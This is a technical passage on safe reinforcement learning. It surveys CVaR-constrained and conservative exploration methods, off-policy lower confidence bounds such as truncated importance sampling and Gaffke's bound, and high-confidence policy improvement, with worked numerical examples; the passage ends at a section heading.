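Another approach separates safety from reward. The agent maximises its return while a second signal, the safety cost, counts unsafe steps. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, put a limit on the CVaR of this cost, meaning the average over the episodes with the highest cost. Their method extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, a network that predicts future returns. A second critic predicts the mean and standard deviation of the future cost. If the cost follows a normal distribution, then

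CVaR of the cost = mean + k(α) × standard deviation

where k is about 1.75 at α = 0.1, 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 0.2 at α = 0.9. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 15, a policy passes at α = 0.9, where its CVaR is 11, and fails at α = 0.1, where it is almost 19. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in Prashanth's method.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near a hazardous area, with a limit of 15. The table gives the results of 300 test runs after training.

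| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC, limit on mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The policy trained with a limit on mean cost met that limit but had a worse tail than SAC, which had no limit. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 kept the average cost of its worst tenth of runs below 15, and it had the lowest return of the five. That average is ten times its mean cost over all runs, so the other nine tenths had almost no cost. A normal distribution describes such costs badly. If a tenth of runs had a cost of 14.3 and the rest had none, the normal formula would give a CVaR of about 9 instead of 14.3.

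Lower risk levels also led to fewer violations during training, but the limit applies to the policy that training is meant to reach. Yang and colleagues say that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly meet the limit while it explores. Early in training, their agents sometimes entered the hazardous area and never got out.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, restrict the agent's actions during exploration. They train a critic to overestimate the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure. The training objective pushes the estimate up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the stored data, so unfamiliar actions look dangerous. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and discards those with an estimate above a threshold. If none passes, it takes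 the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold becomes stricter as the recent failure rate approaches the permitted one.

They also limit how much each update can change the policy, which lets them bound the failure probability of every policy during training. The bound can still be loose. One of its terms is

√(2D) · γ · h / (1 − γ)²

where D is the limit on the size of the update and h is the largest effect, in any state, that one action from the new policy has on the failure probability. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, this term is about 1,400h. Unless the deliberate overestimate offsets it, the bound is useless when h is above 0.0007.

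In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method reduced catastrophic failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. When they set the permitted failure probability to 0, the agents still failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate at first. They point out that an agent cannot avoid every failure if it learns what a failure is only by failing.

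Limiting the CVaR of the cost of failure differs from limiting the probability of failure only when some failures are worse than others. If every failure costs 1 and the probability of failure is p, the CVaR of the cost is p/α as long as p is below α, so either limit can be converted into the other.

### Widening the permitted actions

Engineers often know which actions are cautious, even if they cannot say exactly which are dangerous. For instance, a car is usually safer at low speed. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) presents a method that uses this knowledge by starting with a low speed limit and raising it as the agent learns.

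The agent has several critics, each of which predicts the whole distribution of returns for an action. It pools these predictions with equal weight and trains the policy to maximise the CVaR of the pooled distribution. Suppose four critics predict that the return is certain to be 10, while a fifth predicts a 25% chance of −100 and a 75% chance of 10. The pooled chance of a crash is 5%, as for policy A, so the pooled mean is 4.5 and the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is −45. Averaging the five separate CVaRs would give only −12. Critics tend to disagree where they have little data, so maximising the pooled CVaR steers the agent away from unfamiliar actions as well as from actions with random results.

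This fails if all the critics underestimate the same danger. As a further precaution, training widens the predicted distributions for actions beyond the current speed limit. The agent moves the limit in the direction that increases CVaR, so the limit rises only once the critics' predictions for speeds close to it have become confident.

Stachowicz and Levine trained a one-tenth-scale off-road car on a real figure-eight course. With RACER, the car failed twice during training, both times at low speed, and ended with an average speed of 3.32 metres per second. With SAC, it failed four times, twice at more than 2 metres per second, and ended at 2.92 metres per second. The difference in speed is encouraging, but the failure counts are too small to show much. (The paper's introduction says that failures fell by more than half, whereas these counts show exactly half.)

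The simulations provide stronger evidence. The table shows the average number of rollovers over 250,000 training steps and the final speed in metres per second, with five runs per method.

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
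| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without the allowance for ignorance | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the moving speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER had about a quarter as many rollovers as SAC and was also faster at the end. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that crashes are so extreme that they take up much of a critic's capacity, so an agent that crashes less estimates ordinary driving better. The moving limit prevented about a third of the rollovers with almost no loss of speed. WCSAC trained unstably, which Stachowicz and Levine attribute to its normal distribution. The safety critic in this comparison is a different design from the conservative one, though it dates from about the same time. It was designed for agents with unsafe data from a previous training phase, so the result is not evidence against the conservative version.

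A moderate risk level of about α = 0.1 worked best. At that level the agent was faster than a risk-neutral one and had far fewer failures, but at α = 0.05 and below it became much slower. (Stachowicz and Levine report these levels as 1 − α, or 0.9 and 0.95.) RACER does not guarantee safety, and 69 rollovers would be far too many for a full-sized car. RACER also needs a set of actions that are safe from the start.

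### Exploring on a budget

An operator who already has a working baseline policy can limit the total loss from exploration. Suppose the baseline has an expected return of V per episode, and the operator is willing to lose a share κ of it. Before episode k, the agent adds up lower bounds on the expected returns of all the policies it has run so far and of the one it proposes to run next. It runs the proposed policy only if

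sum of the k lower bounds ≥ (1 − κ) · k · V

and otherwise runs the baseline. This form of limit comes from work on simpler problems in which actions have no lasting effects. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats V as known, because a company usually has plenty of data on the policy that it already uses.

Suppose the baseline returns 1 per episode, κ is 10%, and the only known lower bound on a new policy's expected return is 0. After 100 baseline episodes, the agent can run m exploratory episodes as long as 100 ≥ 0.9 × (100 + m), so m can be at most 11. A twelfth would require a total of 0.9 × 112 = 100.8, so the agent has to run the baseline eight more times first. In the long run, each exploratory episode requires nine baseline episodes. If the data raise the lower bound to 0.5, the same 100 baseline episodes allow 25 exploratory ones. Once the bound reaches 0.9, the agent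 can run the new policy without limit.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to problems in which actions change the state. It sets a minimum for the expected return of the policies that the agent has run, which the agent can bound from its data. The paper also considered a minimum for the rewards the agent receives, but no algorithm can guarantee one, since even the best policy can earn low rewards by chance. Tasks without separate episodes are harder because exploration may leave the agent in a state where even the baseline does badly, so going back to the baseline does not immediately rebuild the budget.

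The limit slows learning, but not by much in the long run. Garcelon and colleagues proved that regret still grows as the square root of training time, as it does without the limit. In tasks with separate episodes, the number of baseline episodes the agent must run grows only logarithmically. Garcelon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inventory problem, where the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. At first the agent mostly followed the baseline, and it explored more freely as its budget grew. It never broke the limit, whereas an unconstrained agent often did during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. The version they tested re-evaluated its earlier policies as new data came in, which helps in practice but is not covered by the regret proof.

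*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) studies agents that do not model their environment, and evaluates new policies with data from earlier ones. It also distinguishes a baseline budget, which constrains the learning algorithm, from a limit on a safety cost, which constrains the optimal policy.

A budget for expected return does not protect against rare disasters. Let B be the baseline, with a return of 4, and let κ again be 10%. If the agent knows only that A's return is at least −100, it must run B for 259 episodes before it can try A once. This keeps early crashes rare. But with enough data, the lower bound on A's expected return rises above 3.6, which is 90% of B's return, and the agent can then run A in every episode despite the crashes.

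The budget also lets an agent build up unused budget over many episodes and then run many poor policies in a row. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by applying the limit to the expected return of every episode. With a baseline return of 1 and a permitted loss of 10%, the agent could not run a policy whose lower bound on return is 0, even after 100 baseline episodes. It could, however, run a mixture that follows the baseline with probability 0.9 and the untested policy with probability 0.1, because the mixture's expected return is at least 0.9. On average, the agent would follow the untested policy in one episode out of ten, with no protection during that episode.

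## Computing a lower confidence bound from another policy's trajectories

An exploration budget limits how often an agent runs an untested policy, but an operator can often evaluate the policy without running it, using trajectories logged from the policy already in use. High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses this log to compute an LCB on the untested policy's expected return. The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy, and the untested policy is called the evaluation policy.

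### Reweighting the log

The log contains too many of some trajectories and too few of others, compared with what the evaluation policy would produce. The operator corrects for this by giving each trajectory an importance weight:

w(τ) = product over t of π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_e is the evaluation policy and π_b the behaviour policy. The environment's terms are the same under both policies and cancel, so the operator needs only the probability with which each policy chooses each logged action.

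The importance-weighted return is X = w(τ)R(τ). Let P_b and P_e be the probabilities of a trajectory under the two policies. The average of X over the behaviour policy's trajectories is

E[X] = Σ P_b(τ) · [P_e(τ) / P_b(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ P_e(τ) R(τ)

which is the expected return of the evaluation policy. The sample mean of X is therefore an unbiased estimate of that return, as long as the environment hasn't changed since the log was made.

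The cancellation fails for trajectories that the behaviour policy can never produce, because they are missing from the first sum. Thomas and colleagues deal with this by using known limits on the return to rescale it to between 0 and 1. A missing trajectory then counts as a zero, so the average can only be too low and an LCB remains valid, though it may be useless. For example, if the log comes entirely from the safe policy B from the earlier example and the evaluation policy is A, every weight is zero and the bound on A's return is −100, the value of a crash.

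### How the weights grow with the length of an episode

Suppose there are two actions and 20 steps. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 0.5, and the evaluation policy picks the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The multiplier averages 1, as it should, but its square averages (3.24 + 0.04)/2 = 1.64. After 20 steps, the largest possible weight is 1.8²⁰, about 127,000, and the mean squared weight is 1.64²⁰, about 19,800.

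Dividing the number of trajectories by the mean squared weight roughly measures how many trajectories from the evaluation policy would carry the same information. By this measure, 100,000 logged trajectories are equivalent to about five from the evaluation policy. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an evaluation policy that picks the first action with probability 0.6.

| Steps | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Worth of 100,000 trajectories | Worth if the policy is 0.6/0.4 |
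|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 12 | 8,400 | 82,000 |
| 10 | 357 | 141 | 710 | 68,000 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 19,800 | 5 | 46,000 |
| 40 | 16 billion | 390 million | less than 1 | 21,000 |

Logged trajectories provide exponentially less information about another policy as episodes get longer, and the loss is faster the more that policy differs from the one that collected the data. The same log may therefore be enough to evaluate a small policy change over many steps, but a large change over only a few.

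Most of the 100,000 trajectories have weights close to zero. For example, a trajectory with ten of each action has a weight of about 0.00004. Most of the estimate comes from the roughly 20 trajectories (0.02%) in which the behaviour policy takes the first action at least 18 times, which the evaluation policy does in 68% of its episodes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) describes a much more extreme case in a small grid world with episodes of up to 100 steps. One trajectory occurred about half the time under the evaluation policy, but its probability under the behaviour policy was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. More than half of the expected value of X came from this trajectory, which no real log would contain. The estimate is therefore almost certain to be far too low, even though it is unbiased.

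A simple improvement is to weight each reward separately. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the reward at step 3 needs only the first three ratios. Thomas developed a version that keeps the estimate from falling below zero, and its mean squared error was typically 1.5 to 15 times smaller than with whole-trajectory weights. Separate weighting helps most when rewards arrive throughout the episode, because a single reward at the end still needs every ratio.

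### Three standard bounds on the mean

An LCB has to account for the rare large values of X. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality is again the sample mean minus a margin proportional to b/√n, where b is now the largest possible value of X and n is the number of trajectories.

In the 20-step example, suppose that every trajectory returns 1, so X equals the weight and the true value is 1. The operator knows only that returns lie between 0 and 1, which makes b about 127,000. With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the margin is 493, so the bound is far below zero, the lowest possible true mean.

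The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the form that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, also uses the sample variance V:

L = (sample mean) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The range b is now divided by n instead of √n. This suits importance weights, because their variance is small compared with the square of their range. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the mean squared weight is never larger than the largest weight. In the example, the mean squared weight is 19,800, and the square of the largest weight is about 16 billion. But the last term alone is 11, so the bound is still negative.

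Anderson's inequality avoids b altogether. Sort the values so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, and let z₀ = 0. Then

L = zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) · min( 1, i/n + ε ), with i from 0 to n − 1 and ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Anderson's inequality amounts to replacing the largest fraction ε of the values with zeros and taking the mean. The size of ε comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Keramati and colleagues used in the opposite direction to make an agent optimistic. In the example ε is 0.43%, so the bound discards about 430 trajectories. These include all the trajectories that matter, so the bound is only about 0.07. Unlike the other two, Anderson's inequality also requires all the trajectories to come from a single behaviour policy.

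### Cutting off the largest values

Thomas and colleagues found a way to keep the Bernstein form without paying for the full range. They choose a cut-off c and replace each X with Y = min(X, c). Since Y is never larger than X,

E[Y] ≤ E[X] = expected return of the evaluation policy

so any LCB on the mean of Y is also an LCB on the expected return. Y lies between 0 and c, and applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to it gives

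L = (mean of Y) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V is now the sample variance of Y. The largest possible weight has disappeared from the formula, so nobody has to work it out. Thomas and colleagues also prove a more general version with a separate cut-off for each trajectory, which is useful when the log comes from several behaviour policies whose weights have different ranges.

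Cutting off large values lowers the mean, so this method can give a lower bound on the return but not an upper bound. It also requires that X is never negative, which is another reason for rescaling the returns first.

A low cut-off removes much of the mean, while a high one makes the margin too wide. The table shows this trade-off in the 20-step example, with 95,000 trajectories and a sample that matches the true distribution.

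| Cut-off c | Mean of Y | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.159 | 0.015 | 0.144 |
| 175 | 0.358 | 0.072 | 0.286 |
| 800 | 0.484 | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 14,000 | 0.889 | 1.854 | −0.965 |

The best bound is about 0.3 when the true value is 1. The choice of c matters little between 175 and 800 but a great deal outside that range.

The proof requires a cut-off that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the operator can't try many cut-offs on the whole log and report the highest bound. Doing so would favour cut-offs that happen to give high bounds on that sample. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 1/20 of the trajectories and use them to estimate the mean and variance of Y for each candidate c. From these estimates they predict the bound that the other 19/20 would give, and pick the c with the highest prediction. They then compute the actual bound from the other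 19/20 alone. Thomas used 1/5 in the dissertation, reasoning that this wastes at most 20% of the data. Neither fraction comes from theory, and Thomas and colleagues call the scheme ad hoc.

A similar 2013 method by Bottou and colleagues sets to zero any weight at or above the fifth-largest in the log. Its cut-off depends on the same data as the bound, so its guarantee is only approximate. Thomas found that the truncated bound was nevertheless higher in every grid-world test, even when both methods used the same kind of importance weights.

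### Mountain car and online advertising

Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They used 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps. The largest possible X was over a billion, but the largest in the sample was about 316, and the best cut-off was around 100. The table shows their results at δ = 0.05 alongside those for a typical sample in the two-action example.

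| Bound | Two-action example (true value 1) | Mountain car (sample mean 0.191) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −492 | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −11 | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.07 | 0.055 |
| Truncated | 0.30 | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are useless in both cases, since any return is at least 0. The truncated bound is 81% of the sample mean in mountain car but less than a third of the true value in the two-action example, where more of the mean comes from very rare trajectories.

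Their second test was a simulator of online advertising, which they trained on data from a large company's website. At each of a user's 20 visits, the policy chose between two groups of advertisements using 31 features of the user, and it received a reward of 1 for each click. Clicks were rare, so the behaviour policy's expected return was about 0.0765 per user. The evaluation policy's expected return was about 0.086, or 12% higher.

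With 2 million trajectories, the truncated bound on the evaluation policy was 0.077, just above the behaviour policy's value. Three million more raised it to 0.0803. Thomas and colleagues then ran the evaluation policy in the simulator for another million trajectories and reported a bound of 0.81 from all 6 million. This looks like a misprint for 0.081, because 0.81 would be more than nine times the policy's true value. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

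Two million trajectories is a lot of data for most applications, though the website had several hundred thousand visitors a day. Thomas later needed far fewer in a test for a different company. That test had 10 visits per user, a new policy about 15% better than the current one, and a separate weight for each reward. With 100,000 trajectories, the truncated lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, above the current policy's 0.432%. The shorter episodes probably explain much of the reduction, but the tests differed in too many ways to be sure.

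### Tighter bounds without a strict guarantee

All four bounds hold for any distribution that meets their conditions. Thomas found them very conservative in practice, with error rates close to zero in every test even though δ allowed 5%. An operator who accepts an approximate guarantee can get a higher bound from the same data.

One option is the t-test, which gave a lower bound that was far too high for policy A because the sample was missing a rare large loss. Importance-weighted returns are skewed the other way. They are never negative, and a sample usually lacks a rare large gain, so the sample mean and the t-test bound both tend to be too low. In the two-action example, a typical sample of 100,000 has a mean of 0.89 and a t-test bound of about 0.54.

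The bootstrap uses the data to estimate the distribution of the sample mean. The operator draws a new sample of the same size from the log, with replacement, and records its mean. After about 2,000 repetitions, a low percentile of the recorded means serves as the bound. Thomas used a version called BCa that corrects for bias and skew. In a million trials with a skewed distribution and between 5 and 2,000 data points, the t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the number of data points grew, while BCa's stayed slightly above 5%.

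Self-normalised weights reduce the noise further by dividing the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If every trajectory returns 1, the estimate is then exactly 1 whatever the weights are. But small samples bias the estimate towards the value of the behaviour policy. With a single trajectory, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that trajectory's return. In the extreme grid-world case, the behaviour policy was worth about 0.90 and the evaluation policy about 0.97, and the self-normalised estimates were still close to 0.90 after 4 million trajectories.

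This bias is harmless when the evaluation policy is better than the behaviour policy, but dangerous when the evaluation policy is worse. Thomas combined self-normalised weights with BCa and got the tightest bounds of the methods tested. But when the log came from a behaviour policy with value 0.97 and the evaluation policy had value 0.90, the lower bound was on average above the evaluation policy's true value for small samples. Thomas argues that the method is still usable because its bound rarely exceeded the value of the better policy, and so would rarely make a worse policy look like an improvement. This argument works for an operator who compares the bound with the behaviour policy's value, but not for one who only needs the return to stay above some lower minimum, since the bound could exceed that minimum when the policy's true value does not.

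### Using what is known about the task

Another approach replaces the sample variance with a theoretical limit. The logarithm of the mean squared weight is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, called the Rényi divergence of order 2. If M is the mean squared weight and returns lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the sample mean is at most M/n, and Cantelli's inequality gives

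L = (sample mean) − √( (1 − δ) M / (δn) )

This formula doesn't include the largest weight. In the two-action example the margin is 1.94, which is much narrower than the Bernstein margin but still too wide to be useful. The operator also has to know M or an upper bound on it. That is easy here because the action probabilities are the same at every step, but in general M depends on which states the policies visit. The method works best for small policy changes, where M is close to 1.

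A doubly robust estimate combines importance weights with a learned model. For a one-step problem it is

q(s) + w · ( R − q(s, a) )

where q(s, a) is the model's prediction of the return for action a, and q(s) is the average of those predictions over the evaluation policy's actions. The weight now multiplies only the model's error, so an accurate model removes most of the noise. If the model is wrong, the second term corrects it on average, provided that the weights are right and the operator trained the model on separate data. The correction can be negative, however, so the estimate can fall below zero and the truncated bound no longer applies directly. Practitioners commonly use approximate normal or bootstrap bounds instead.

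*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes conditions under which doubly robust estimates have the lowest variance that any method can achieve without assuming a specific form for the model. It also cites a result that this lowest variance can grow polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially. Methods that achieve this rely on the future depending only on the current state. They weight each state and action by how often the evaluation policy reaches it relative to the policy that collected the data, instead of weighting whole trajectories. Those weights are unknown, so the operator must estimate them, and a guarantee for a given sample size must also account for the estimation error.

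An operator can also drop the weights and simulate the evaluation policy in a learned model of the environment. This makes good use of data when the model is right. Thomas notes that a 2007 method of this kind by Mannor and colleagues has formulas for its bias and variance, but that they contain the environment's true transition probabilities. Substituting estimates makes the guarantee approximate.

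Value-function methods estimate the evaluation policy's expected return from each state. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies the case in which this value is a weighted sum of d known features, and bounds the error by a constant times

V_max / (1 − γ) · √( C (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

V_max is the largest possible value, and C measures how well the data cover the situations the evaluation policy would meet. The operator can compute C from the log, and C may stay moderate even when importance weights are extremely large. The formula leaves out the constant, so it shows how the error scales but doesn't give a usable LCB. The result also gives no guarantee if the features cannot represent the true value.

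### The tightest bounds in 2026

The largest recent advance needs no model. In 2005, the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a bound for independent, nonnegative data but could not prove that it was always valid. Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. The bound takes four steps:

1. Add a zero to the n observed values.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that add up to 1. One way is to draw n + 1 numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum.
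3. Take the weighted average of the values, and repeat this with new weights many times.
4. Report the δ-quantile of these averages as the lower bound.

An operator can also compute the quantile without random draws, and *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides Python and R software for this. The procedure resembles a bootstrap, but the added zero makes the guarantee exact.

Importance-weighted returns satisfy the theorem's conditions if the trajectories are independent and the returns are at least 0. The values need no upper limit, so we don't have to choose a cut-off or set aside data. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) note in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that the values don't have to come from the same distribution. If their means differ, the result is a lower bound on the largest mean. The bound is therefore valid for a log from several behaviour policies, even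 if some never take certain actions, because none of the resulting means is higher than the evaluation policy's expected return.

In the two-action example, a typical sample gives a Gaffke bound of about 0.62. That is about twice the truncated bound of 0.30, and higher even than the 0.54 from the t-test, which has no strict guarantee. The t-test subtracts the same margin whatever the shape of the data, while Gaffke's bound accounts for the uncertainty being mostly on the upper side.

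It also improves on Hoeffding's inequality when the operator can run the policy directly. After twenty runs of policy A without a crash, Hoeffding's bound on the return was about −20. On the scale from 0 to 1, all twenty returns equal 1, and Gaffke's bound is δ^(1/n) = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861, which corresponds to a return of about −5. To show that A's average is above 4, the operator would need about 7,000 trials instead of 72,500. (That is still about 340 crashes.)

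In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) compared the two-sided version of Gaffke's bound with several other intervals on simulated data between 0 and 1. Gaffke's was the shortest in every setting. For 1,000 values that equal 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, its average width at 95% confidence was 0.038, compared with about 0.070 for another method whose width also approaches that of a normal approximation in large samples. They also prove that another valid interval is never longer than Gaffke's and sometimes shorter, but the improvement is small in practice. Bissias and Learned-Miller prove that no valid lower bound that ranks samples in the same order as Gaffke's can be higher. The two results are compatible because the improved interval ranks some samples differently.

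The other main line of work builds bounds from betting. To test whether the mean could be as low as m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the values will be higher than m. After each value X, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing X and never larger than 1/m. If the true mean is m or less, the bets are not favourable on average, so the chance of finishing with at least 1/δ is at most δ. A gambler who does finish with that much has therefore shown that m is too low. In the twenty clean runs of A, a gambler who always bets the maximum multiplies the wealth by 1/m each time. The final wealth reaches 1/δ = 20 for every m up to 0.861, the same bound as Gaffke's.

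With less uniform data, the result depends on how the gambler bets. *STaR-Bets* (2025) improved on earlier strategies by adjusting the bets to the remaining distance from the target. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, derived a strategy whose interval becomes as narrow as one from a normal approximation in large samples. In their simulations, for all sufficiently large samples, it beat STaR-Bets and was competitive with Gaffke's method.

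They also tested a version that multiplies the target by a random number between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to reach. This version generally gave narrower intervals than Gaffke's, and they are the tightest so far for data between 0 and 1. Ming and colleagues did not include either version in their comparison, so their finding that Gaffke's interval was always the shortest doesn't contradict this. Because the number is random, two operators with the same log can get different bounds, and an operator who redraws the number until the bound is high enough loses the guarantee.

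Betting has a clear advantage over Gaffke's method because it doesn't require independent values. Each value only needs to have the same expected value given everything that came before. Importance-weighted returns can meet this condition even if the operator kept changing the behaviour policy in response to earlier results, because the weights correct for whichever policy was in use. But the method of Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas requires values between 0 and 1, so the operator would first have to truncate the weighted returns at a fixed cut-off and divide by it. Neither they nor Ming and colleagues tested their methods on importance-weighted returns, which have much heavier tails than most of the distributions in their simulations.

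Gaffke's bound is now the natural first choice when the trajectories are independent and the log is fixed. An operator who checks the bound repeatedly as data arrive needs one that holds at all times simultaneously, because stopping at a favourable moment can raise the failure probability of a fixed-sample bound above δ. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) uses betting to construct such bounds, and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) also develops them. Both papers treat problems with one action per episode, so each importance weight is a single ratio instead of a product of many.

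## Deciding which new policy to run

A lower confidence bound (LCB) can show that a policy is good enough to replace the baseline, but the operator still has to find a policy worth testing. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a learning algorithm that finds a new policy and tests it. The algorithm returns the new policy if the policy's LCB reaches a chosen minimum, usually the baseline's expected return. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the baseline stays in use.

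### One candidate and one test

The operator supplies the logged trajectories, the minimum and the error probability δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy, using only the training set.
3. Compute the candidate's LCB from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise return "no solution found".

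The search has to find a policy that will both perform well and pass the test. For each candidate policy, the algorithm uses the training set to predict the LCB that the larger test set would give. The policy's score is this prediction if it is below the minimum, and the policy's estimated return otherwise. With a minimum of 0.5, a policy with a predicted LCB of 0.4 and an estimated return of 0.9 scores 0.4, so it ranks below a policy with a predicted LCB of 0.55 and an estimated return of 0.7, which scores 0.7.

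The test set plays no part in choosing the candidate, so a bad search can waste the test on a poor candidate but can't invalidate the guarantee. An operator could use any learning algorithm to choose the candidate and any valid LCB to test it. For example, an operator today could use Gaffke's bound instead of the truncated bound from 2015.

### Why the algorithm tests only one policy

Suppose an operator tests 20 candidates at δ = 0.05 and runs any that passes. If all 20 are below the minimum and the tests are independent, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests that share a data set are usually not independent, and then the operator knows only that the chance is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is true of any probability.

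Searching for a policy and testing it on the same data has the same problem, because the search compares many policies and keeps the one that looks best. Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments and got error rates well above δ.

The operator could instead test each of the 20 candidates at δ = 0.0025. The main part of the truncated bound's margin is proportional to √ln(2/δ), so it would grow by about 35%. Setting aside a fifth of the data widens the margin by only about 12%, however many policies the search considers.

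The guarantee limits the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum, counting runs that return no policy at all. The probability that a returned policy is below the minimum can therefore exceed δ. Thomas gives the example of an algorithm that returns a bad policy 5% of the time and "no solution found" otherwise. It meets the definition of safety at δ = 0.05, even though every policy it returns is bad.

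A milder version could easily happen in practice. Suppose 1,000 operators use the procedure, and 900 of them have candidates below the minimum. If the test wrongly passes 5% of those and correctly passes half of the 100 good candidates, it approves 45 bad policies and 50 good ones. Nearly half of the approved policies are bad, even though the test had the promised error rate for every operator.

### Keeping the candidate close to the baseline

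When the training set is small, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those trajectories but then fails the test. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) explains that an optimiser with enough freedom puts as much probability as it can on the best outcome in the log.

Thomas and colleagues prevent this by searching only among mixtures of a new policy π and the baseline π₀:

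mixed policy(a | s) = λ π(a | s) + (1 − λ) π₀(a | s)

If λ is 0.5 and the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The limit also keeps the importance weights small. In the earlier two-action example with 20 steps, a λ of 0.2 allows at most a 0.6/0.4 policy, and 100,000 logged trajectories are then worth about 46,000 from the new policy. A λ of 0.8 allows a 0.9/0.1 policy, and the same 100,000 are then worth about five.

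The algorithm chooses λ by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, finds the best mixture using all but one of them, and scores that mixture on the part it left out. It repeats this for every part and keeps the λ with the best total score.

Metelli and colleagues build the limit on policy change into the objective. Their algorithm maximises a lower bound whose margin grows as the new policy moves away from the one that collected the data, and then collects a new batch. However, the bound is sure to hold only for a policy chosen before seeing the data, and the algorithm uses the data to pick the policy with the highest bound. The bound is still a useful training objective, but an operator who needs a guarantee would have to test the final policy on fresh data.

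### Repeating the procedure

An operator can also use the approved policy to collect more data and then look for a further improvement. Thomas and colleagues call this version Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies that starts with only the baseline. In each round, it runs the listed policy with the highest estimated return. It adds a fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set, then tests one new candidate. After approving a candidate that is expected to be an improvement, it empties the test set.

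Emptying the test set makes it harder for the next candidate to pass, because only the newest data can be used to test it. A variant called Daedalus2 keeps all the test data, but its guarantee is exact only until the first change of policy. After that, the old test data have helped decide which policy ran, which influenced the later trajectories and therefore the next candidate. Testing that candidate on the old data is slightly circular. Thomas argues that the effect is small, because only a yes-or-no result passes from the test to the next round, and that the exact bound is conservative enough to make up for it.

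The error probability δ applies to each round separately. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the bound after ten rounds is therefore 50% rather than 10%, and after 20 rounds it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The erratum leaves open whether the slightly lower bound of 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ holds, which would be about 40% after ten rounds. An operator can keep the total error probability over ten rounds to at most 5% by setting δ to 0.005 in each round, but this requires more data.

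### Results on three tasks

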